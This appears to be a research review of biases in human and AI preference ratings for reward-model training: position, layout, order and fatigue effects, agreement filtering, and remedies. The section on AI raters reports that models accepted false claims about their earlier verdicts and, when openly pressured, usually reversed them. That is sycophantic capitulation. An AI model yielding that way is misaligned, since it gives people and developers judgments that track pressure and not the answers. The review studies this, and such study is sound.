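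Accuracy is an even worse guide here than in Wu's experiment. Wu tested every model on labels without the added swaps. A developer normally holds back some of the raters' labels for testing, and these reflect the same taste for assertiveness, so a reward model that had learned the bias would score better.

### Five layouts, five sets of models

Kern and colleagues tested whether real differences in rating layout affect trained models. In the hate speech experiment described earlier, four groups of raters answered questions about hateful and offensive language in different orders, and a fifth group saw both options on one screen and ticked whichever applied. The researchers trained a separate version of BERT, an older language model often adapted to classify text, on each group's labels for 2,250 tweets. They then tested the models on another 750 tweets with labels from all five layouts.

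The table shows the range across layouts. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on the "yes" and "no" labels. An agreement score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" labels | 51.6–59.0% | 26.8–33.5% |
| Agreement between layouts, raters' majority labels | 0.63–0.74 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Agreement between layouts, model predictions | 0.68–0.90 | 0.75–0.84 |
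| Balanced accuracy of the models | 77.2–80.2% | 68.1–70.4% |

In most cases, the models agreed with each other more than the raters did, especially about hate speech. Training on thousands of labels seems to have averaged out much of the disagreement between individual raters.

The layout with the clearest effect on the trained model showed the "hateful" and "offensive" options on a single screen. Raters who used it marked the fewest tweets as offensive. The model trained on their labels had an agreement of 0.68 to 0.75 with the other models when predicting offensive language, while the other models agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. Kern and colleagues suggest that some raters ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing both options together made them distinguish more sharply between hateful and offensive tweets.

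None of the models consistently did best on test labels from its own layout, as it should have if it had learned that layout's quirks. No layout was clearly best overall either. The single screen produced the least accurate model for offensive language, and asking about hate speech second produced the least accurate one for hate speech.

Each layout had different raters, so some of the differences between models may come from the raters rather than the layout. Comparing two groups of raters who used the same layout would have shown how much. The models were also classifiers trained to label individual tweets, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy.

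### An evaluator that learned the order of replies

A model can develop an order effect that its raters did not cause. For example, the evaluator described earlier usually chose whichever reply came first. *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), an earlier account of that work, describes how the problem began.

In the first attempt, Kirin always gave the evaluator the preferred reply first. The evaluator learned to output about +13 for every pair, in either order, and reached 100% accuracy in both training and testing without learning anything about preference. Kirin then swapped the order of the replies in half the training pairs, chosen at random. The evaluator stopped giving every pair the same score, but after two passes through the data it still gave the first reply a bonus of about 1.25.

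Training on randomly ordered replies does not keep reinforcing such a bonus, and it had disappeared by the fifth pass. Over the same period, accuracy when the preferred reply came first fell from 95.2% to 62.4%. Kirin attributed this drop to overfitting, but the evaluator later scored 64.7% with the order effect removed, which suggests that much of the 95.2% came from the bonus and was lost as the bonus faded.

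None of this is a human position effect, because the dataset labels each reply "chosen" or "rejected" and Kirin's program decided which to present first. Other reward models also have order effects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports deviations of 2% to 28% across answer positions. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that its pairwise reward model at first favoured the later response, but that this bias largely disappeared during further training.

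### Estimating position and dropping it

If the order varied and the developer recorded it, the simplest correction is to estimate the position bonus b, as described earlier, and leave it out when scoring new answers. In the example with a second-place bonus of 1.5, this recovers the true gap of 0.5.

The correction can't restore all the information lost when raters favour one side. With a position effect of b = 1.5, even a developer who knew b exactly would need about 56% more comparisons to estimate the gap of 0.5 as precisely as they could with no position effect.

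A developer could add a similar term for length or assertiveness. But raters may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, and subtracting the whole effect of length would also remove the effect of completeness. Position is easier to correct for because it doesn't affect an answer's quality.

Other corrections are designed to identify doubtful labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method in which the chance of a reversed label depends on the content of the pair. This suits errors that are concentrated in confusing pairs. A taste that nearly all raters share is harder to detect because their labels agree and look like an ordinary preference.

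### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to judge whether each choice looks biased. They add a rationality parameter, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(r_A - r_B)))

When β is 1, this is the usual formula. When β is 0, the choice is a coin flip whatever the scores, so the reward model learns nothing from it. Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison:

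β = 1/(1 + exp(-k(θ - D)))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A comparison with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05, so the first is almost fully kept and the second almost discarded.

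The researchers tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke known errors of reasoning. In one example, people read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice. Many then think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. For each question, the researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one. They simulated all the ratings by marking the biased answer as preferred, usually three times out of four.

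They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, which originally gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger set. After training, the figures were:

| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller set, with three biased labels per correct one, the adjusted version reached 49.2% and the fixed version about 10%, though the test had only 21 questions. The adjustment did not significantly change results on a separate test of truthfulness.

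Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1. They had little chance of helping, because a fixed β rescales every gap by the same factor, so the answer with three of the four votes still wins. Adjusting β can reverse the result by giving those three votes almost no weight.

The improvement therefore depends mostly on the judge's accuracy. On the larger set, the judge picked out the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. Compared with a fixed β, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time. A judge this accurate could have labelled the pairs itself, so it is unclear what the simulated raters added.

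Accuracy also depended on what the judge assessed. When Horter and colleagues based β on the judge's assessment of the chosen answer, accuracy on the smaller set was 54.6%. It fell back to 9.4% when they based β only on how likely the question was to provoke bias, which gave correct and biased choices on the same question the same weight.

### Who decides what counts as biased

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly chose risks paternalism. They respond that they do this only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is persuasive for the Linda problem, because a rule of probability determines the correct answer and most people would accept the correction once they saw it.

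Ratings of ordinary answers rarely come with such a rule. If a rater prefers the long carpet answer because of its warning, a judge could label her overcautious or label the raters who skipped the warning careless. The people who trained the judge and wrote its instructions would then decide which preferences the finished model learns. A judge that favours short answers would give less weight to raters who like detail, and the resulting reward model would look less biased by that judge's standard.

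The method is also a poor fit for most order effects. The judge receives the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but no information about how the task was laid out. A rater who chose an answer because it was on the right may still have made a sensible choice based on content, and the judge would have no basis for giving that choice less weight.

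## Which rating protocols reduce these effects?

A developer who controls the layout can vary the position of the answers and record it, instead of relying on a judge to guess which choices position influenced. Most remedies at the collection stage similarly vary a feature that shouldn't matter or hide it from the rater. Many are sensible and inexpensive, but researchers have tested few of them on ratings of AI answers.

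### Balancing positions

Counterbalancing shows each answer in each position equally often, so both answers benefit equally often from any position effect. This works whatever the size or direction of the effect, and it requires no extra ratings if several people already rate each pair.

Choosing the order at random for each rater can leave individual pairs unbalanced. With three raters, all three will see the same order a quarter of the time, and the response in the favored position will keep its full advantage. Assigning two of four raters to each order prevents this. Asking each rater to judge both orders doubles the number of judgments, but it also shows whether that rater leans towards one side.

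Balancing leaves the noise in each choice, so developers should still record the order and estimate the position bonus during training.

### A separate order for each rater

To reduce sequence effects, Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separate random order. The workers they studied all saw the items in the same order, so averaging their scores left much of the bias in place.

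They did not test giving each worker a different order, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose the previous item shifts a score up or down by 0.09 standard deviations. If 15 workers see the same order, their average keeps the whole shift. If they see 15 different orders, the typical shift in the average falls to 0.09/√15, or about 0.02. With three workers it is still about 0.05, so varying the order helps less in datasets with few raters per item.

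Giving each rater a separate order takes little more than some extra programming. It doesn't prevent fatigue, but it spreads the effect evenly across items, so no item's ratings are skewed because it always comes last.

### Practice, shorter sessions and hidden checks

Practice items target the unsteady ratings at the start of a session, and shorter sessions target the fatigue at the end. The two remedies can conflict, because Mathur and colleagues found that reliable workers' scores depended most on the previous score early in a 100-sentence set. If sessions stopped after the first third and workers had to readjust to the scale each time, the average dependence would be 0.044 instead of about 0.03.

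Short sessions may therefore need to start with a few practice items whose ratings the developer discards. Ten practice items before every 40 real ones would add about 25% to the cost. Neither short sessions nor practice items have been tested as remedies, because the studies of fatigue did not compare sessions of different lengths. The driving-game experiments found that training people to judge by a particular standard can also shift their choices, but this changes what they judge more than how consistently they judge it.

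Practice is unlikely to help people who aren't trying. Among workers who failed the quality checks, the dependence was 0.179 in the first third of the set and 0.225 in the last. Thirty of the 100 items were checks: ten deliberately damaged translations, ten translations by human experts and ten repeats. A careful worker should score the damaged translations lower, the expert ones highly and the repeats about the same as before.

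Removing workers who fail such checks is a reasonable way to reduce assimilation, but it does not remove a bias that careful workers also have. The scores of workers who failed depended on the previous item about six times as strongly as the scores of reliable workers.

### One quality at a time

Asking raters separate questions about correctness, tone and completeness is meant to reduce both the halo effect and disagreement about what "better" means. If the same person answers every question, one impression can still influence all the marks. Assigning a different rater to each quality prevents a rater's mark for tone from affecting her mark for correctness.

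This protocol doesn't prevent an answer's tone from affecting the rater. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, the people who checked answers for errors never scored assertiveness, yet they reported far fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

There is better evidence that questions on the same form affect each other, though it comes from labels for tweets. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed the human labels from the hate speech experiment described earlier. The share of tweets that people called offensive was about 6 percentage points lower when they judged offensive and hateful language together rather than separately. This shows that the layout affects the labels, but not which layout produces better ones.

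Using separate raters for each quality takes more work. If an answer needs three ratings on each of five qualities, a shared form requires three readings of the answer and separate raters require fifteen. A compromise would be to use separate raters only for correctness, which people find hard to judge and tend to infer from their general impression.

### Help with checking facts

Fact-checking aids are meant to keep raters from treating confidence, warmth or length as a sign of accuracy. Telling raters to look things up is not enough, since raters in the Hosking study were told to do so and still missed most of the errors.

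A stronger aid would put the relevant facts beside the answers, such as a sourced note that hot water can set a wine stain. This is plausible but untested as a way to collect preferences. Someone would also have to find the facts, and ten minutes of checking would cost about £2.20 at the hourly pay in the Hosking study. If an AI system writes the notes instead, raters may trust a note because it sounds confident, as they do with answers.

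Splitting an answer into claims goes further. Someone rewrites the carpet answer as a list of plain statements, such as "cold water is safe for wool", and raters judge each one without seeing the rest. This should reduce the influence of tone and limit the halo effect. If the statements appear in random order, it should also stop a mistake's position in the original answer from affecting the ratings.

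This method is also untested here. Raters can't tell from a list of claims whether an answer is clear, tactful or well organised, or whether it left out a necessary warning. Rewriting can also change the meaning. Dropping "probably" from "Cold water is probably best" makes the claim stronger, and a rater would mark down the answer for a claim it doesn't contain. Developers could use the claims to judge accuracy and the full answer to judge everything else.

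### Allowing ties

A tie option targets choices raters make only because they have to pick one. Suppose 30% of raters see no difference between two answers, and 60% of those raters pick the second when forced to choose. If everyone else splits evenly, the second answer wins by 53% to 47%, about the size of the lean in the NVIDIA data. If the undecided raters declare a tie instead, that lead disappears.

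Wang and colleagues did not let raters mark a pair as tied. However, several paid raters judged each pair, and their disagreement left 22% of samples with an average rating that rounded to zero, which is effectively a tie.

*PARIKSHA* allowed ties and found no clear position effect, but this is only indirect evidence that ties reduce the effect, because the project differed from NVIDIA's in many other ways. A direct test would have all raters judge the same pairs and give half of them a tie button. Some raters would probably choose ties to avoid thinking, and developers would have fewer decided pairs to train on.

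### What agreement between raters shows

Adding raters reduces random error, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of raters. Neither adding raters nor keeping only the judgments they agree on reduces a bias that they share.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements, such as -3 against 3, count much more than small ones, such as -1 against 1. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when they removed outlying judgments and then dropped tasks whose remaining judgments were still far apart. For example, if a task had judgments of -3, -1, 2 and 3, they would remove the -3 and then drop the task because the other three still spanned 4 points. Also dropping tasks whose judgments averaged about zero raised kappa to 0.878.

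These steps can produce perfect agreement among raters who have no preference. Suppose that for every pair of answers, each rater flips a coin between "Response 1 is slightly better" and "Response 2 is slightly better". With five raters, at least three always choose the same option, so the three most similar judgments are identical. With three raters, the judgments are either unanimous or average about zero, and the filter removes the ones that average about zero. In both cases the remaining judgments agree completely, so kappa is 1.

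Keeping only the tasks on which all raters agree can also strengthen a shared bias. If position alone gives each of three raters a 60% chance of picking Response 2, all three pick it 21.6% of the time and all three pick Response 1 only 6.4% of the time. Response 2 then wins 77% of the tasks that are kept.

The real raters agreed more often than chance, with a raw kappa of 0.489. Filtering probably removed many careless judgments, along with some from people whose tastes differed from the majority's. But kappa rose to 0.878 mostly because the filtering selected for agreement. A better check would be to show the remaining pairs to new raters in the opposite order and measure how often they agree with the filtered labels.

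### Scores or comparisons

Comparing two answers cancels anything that raises or lowers both equally, such as a rater's strict mood, but it introduces a position effect, in which an answer's place on the left or right affects the choice. Scoring answers one at a time avoids the position effect, but the scores depend more on earlier items and on how each rater uses the scale.

Comparisons may also reveal finer differences than scores do. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for the consistent preferences in 45.5% of the NVIDIA pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

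The rule for combining judgments could account for some of that 45.5%. If raters with no preference choose at random, three raters all agree 25% of the time. At least three agree 62.5% of the time when there are four raters, and always when there are five. If three-quarters of these pairs had three raters and the rest had five, random choices alone would produce a "consistent" preference in about 44% of them. Raters may well have noticed real differences that the scores missed, but a position effect or a shared taste for some style could also have decided pairs that were otherwise equal.

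This also wasn't a clean comparison of formats, because the same people gave both the scores and the preferences with both answers in front of them, which made the scores partly comparative. To separate the formats, a researcher would have to assign some raters to single answers and others to pairs.

For training, neither format had a clear advantage. Wang and colleagues built reward models from the two kinds of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is supposed to be better:

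| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strong preferences weighted more | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Collecting both scores and comparisons seems worthwhile if the budget allows, although the gain over helpfulness scores alone was small. The benchmark measures how often a model picks the intended answer, so it doesn't show which format is less biased. If developers can afford only one, comparisons have the advantage that balancing the answers' positions easily cancels their main order effect.

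### Do written reasons help?

Asking raters to explain their choices might slow them down and make careless work easier to spot. The NVIDIA project asked every rater for a reason, so it can't show whether giving one changed their choices. Wang and colleagues did test whether the reasons were useful for training. A model trained to write out a comparison before naming the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0.

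Wu's experiment with secretly swapped answers gives a stronger reason for doubt. The 50 raters failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, which sounds as though nearly everyone defended an answer they had rejected, but what they wrote was more mixed:

| What the rater wrote | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
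| Gave reasons too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

About a third of the raters' justifications matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that these raters remembered something about it even though they didn't object to the substitute. Only a fifth clearly praised the substitute. The largest group contained comments like "Good response. I like it", which wouldn't help a developer audit the choice. Language models sorted the justifications into these groups, and Wu describes a manual check of the first round.

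The swap came after the choice, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the choice was sound. A rater can compare two answers carefully, click the better one and then forget the details. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference data, because a real platform would store the rater's original choice, not the substitute. To test whether a rater's preference was stable, Wu would have had to show the same pair again later. The page also showed only one answer, while professional platforms often show both, which would make a swap easier to notice.

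Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, to report their confidence, or to judge answers in tournaments with consistency checks. The study did not test these ideas.

### Replacing people with AI raters

An AI rater can judge each pair in a fresh conversation, so earlier items don't influence it and it doesn't get tired. AI ratings are also cheap enough to collect for every pair in both orders. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI preferences cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

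Researchers trained some language models on human preferences and others on preferences from PaLM 2, a family of Google models released in 2023. People then compared the output of these models with that of a model trained on neither. For summaries, they preferred the model trained on human preferences 73% of the time and the one trained on AI preferences 71% of the time. When people compared those two models directly, they preferred each one half the time.

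However, people judged these comparisons, so a bias they shared with the AI raters would not have counted against either method. Both trained models also wrote longer summaries than the untrained one, and their win rates fell to 61% and 59% after an adjustment for length.

### Position effects in AI raters

The AI raters in that study often followed position. Lee and colleagues swapped the order of each pair and counted how often the model picked the same position again:

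| PaLM 2 model | Same position after a swap | Position it usually favoured | Implied share for that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | First | 58% |
| Small | 21% | Second | 59% |
| Extra small | 56% | Second | 77% |

The last column combines these cases with the pairs on which the model kept the same answer, so it can be compared with the 53.3% for Response 2 in NVIDIA's human data. Even the largest model favored one position more than those raters did, although the tasks differed.

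Lee and colleagues dealt with position bias by asking the model for the probability that an answer is better in each order, then averaging the two. If the model gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the label becomes 60%. If the model's ratings depend only on position, and it gives A 90% and then 10%, the label becomes 50%, which favours neither answer.

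Effects in more recent studies range from small to very large. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rank five answers at a time, shown in random order. Without an order effect, each position would hold the top-ranked answer about 20% of the time, but the actual shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. The AI raters in *PRIMEAPE* changed their verdict in more than a third of comparisons when the answers were swapped.

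The small overall effect may understate how much order changed individual rankings. GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers shown in a new order each time and a setting that should make its output nearly the same for an identical prompt. Agreement on the top answer was only 0.71, which means that two rankings of the same set put different answers first between a fifth and a quarter of the time. Much of that disagreement probably came from the order, but the effect nearly disappeared from the overall shares because it didn't consistently favour one position.

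Training can reduce position bias in AI raters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a rater that writes its own list of criteria before comparing two answers. They shuffled the order of the answers during training and report that this greatly reduced the bias. When they used the rater, they still asked for a verdict in both orders as a precaution.

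Xu and colleagues averaged the two verdicts in one method and kept only pairs with matching verdicts in another. Discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts removes many choices that depended on position, but it also removes close pairs, so the remaining labels will overstate the rater's reliability.

### Trait lists for language models

The order of words within a description can matter to AI raters too. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Asch's trait lists into a hiring task for three models current in January 2025. Each of 200 pairs described two candidates with the same six adjectives, with the three good traits first for one candidate and the three bad ones first for the other.

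| Model | Choosing from a pair: good first / bad first | Rated alone, higher score: good first / bad first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% / 31% | 9.5% / 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% / 47.5% | 1.5% / 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refused to choose | 5% / 17.5% |

GPT-4o showed a primacy effect when it chose between two candidates and a recency effect when it rated them separately, so changing the format reversed the bias. Gemini's even split in the pairs doesn't prove that order had no effect, because a model that always picked candidate A would also split evenly when the order of the candidates was random.

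In the separate ratings, all three models leaned towards the list that ended well, though GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both versions the same score. Asch's students leaned towards the other list. These are older models and the task is very artificial, so the results are mainly a warning against assuming that an AI rater will share people's order effects or be free of them.

### What else changes an AI rater's verdict

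Wu ran a version of the swap experiment on fifteen models. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

This looks much better than the human result, but the models could reread both answers and their own explanation. When their first reply was just a letter with no explanation, four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

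Open pressure worked on nearly all of the models. Wu correctly stated which answer each model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with valid data. Developers can avoid both problems by collecting each verdict in a fresh conversation and not discussing it. The result about pressure still matters if the instructions hint at which answer the developer hopes will win.

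Ordinary design choices are harder to avoid. Reiter and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets as offensive or hateful under twelve versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model judged offensiveness and hatefulness together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

When a model repeated exactly the same task, it usually gave the same labels, with a median agreement of 0.91. Between different versions of the task, median agreement fell to 0.76, even though combining three runs of each version should have reduced random differences. Agreement with the majority of human raters was only 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version.

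Design also affected people, but less than it affected the models. Across comparable versions, the standard deviation in the share of "offensive" labels was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 3.3 for people. For "hate speech" labels, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The versions for people and models weren't identical, so the exact ratios aren't very informative.

An effect could also run in opposite directions in people and models. Judging both qualities together lowered people's use of the offensive label by about 6 points but raised the models' use of it by about 3. Showing six tweets at once lowered the models' share of offensive labels by about 6 points, so batching items to save money can bring back the influence of neighbouring items, which separate conversations avoid. Asking for a confidence score also changed the labels.

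These labels were for tweets, not preferences between answers, and a design effect that shifts all labels equally might cancel out when two answers are compared. Still, the results show why repeating one prompt is a poor test of an AI rater. Developers should at least swap the order of the answers, try a second reasonable version of the instructions, and compare the AI's ratings with human judgments on the same pairs.

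### Matching remedies to effects

| Effect | Remedy | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answers | Show both orders equally often and record them | Almost none with several raters; double for one rater or an AI rater | Strong, because the design cancels the average bias |
| Position as a tie-breaker | Allow ties | Fewer decided pairs | Indirect |
| Influence of earlier items | Separate random order for each rater | Some programming | Recommended but untested; sound in theory |
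| Unsteady use of the scale at first | Practice items | Ratings to discard | Untested; indirect support from tweet and translation tasks is limited to translation |
| Fatigue | Shorter sessions | More starts, more practice | Recommended but untested |
| Careless rating | Hidden checks and repeats | Up to 30% of items in one project | Moderate, from translation ratings |
| Halo between marks | Separate raters for each quality | Several times more reading | Partial; tone still influences judgments of fact |
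| Tone or length as a cue to accuracy | Verified facts beside the answer, or separate claims | Research and rewriting | Plausible but untested |
| Order within an answer | Separate claims in random order | Loses the answer's structure | Untested |
| Wording of the question | Name the quality and compare two wordings | A second group of raters | Limited |
| Random error | Several raters per item | Rises with each rater | Strong for random error, none for shared bias |
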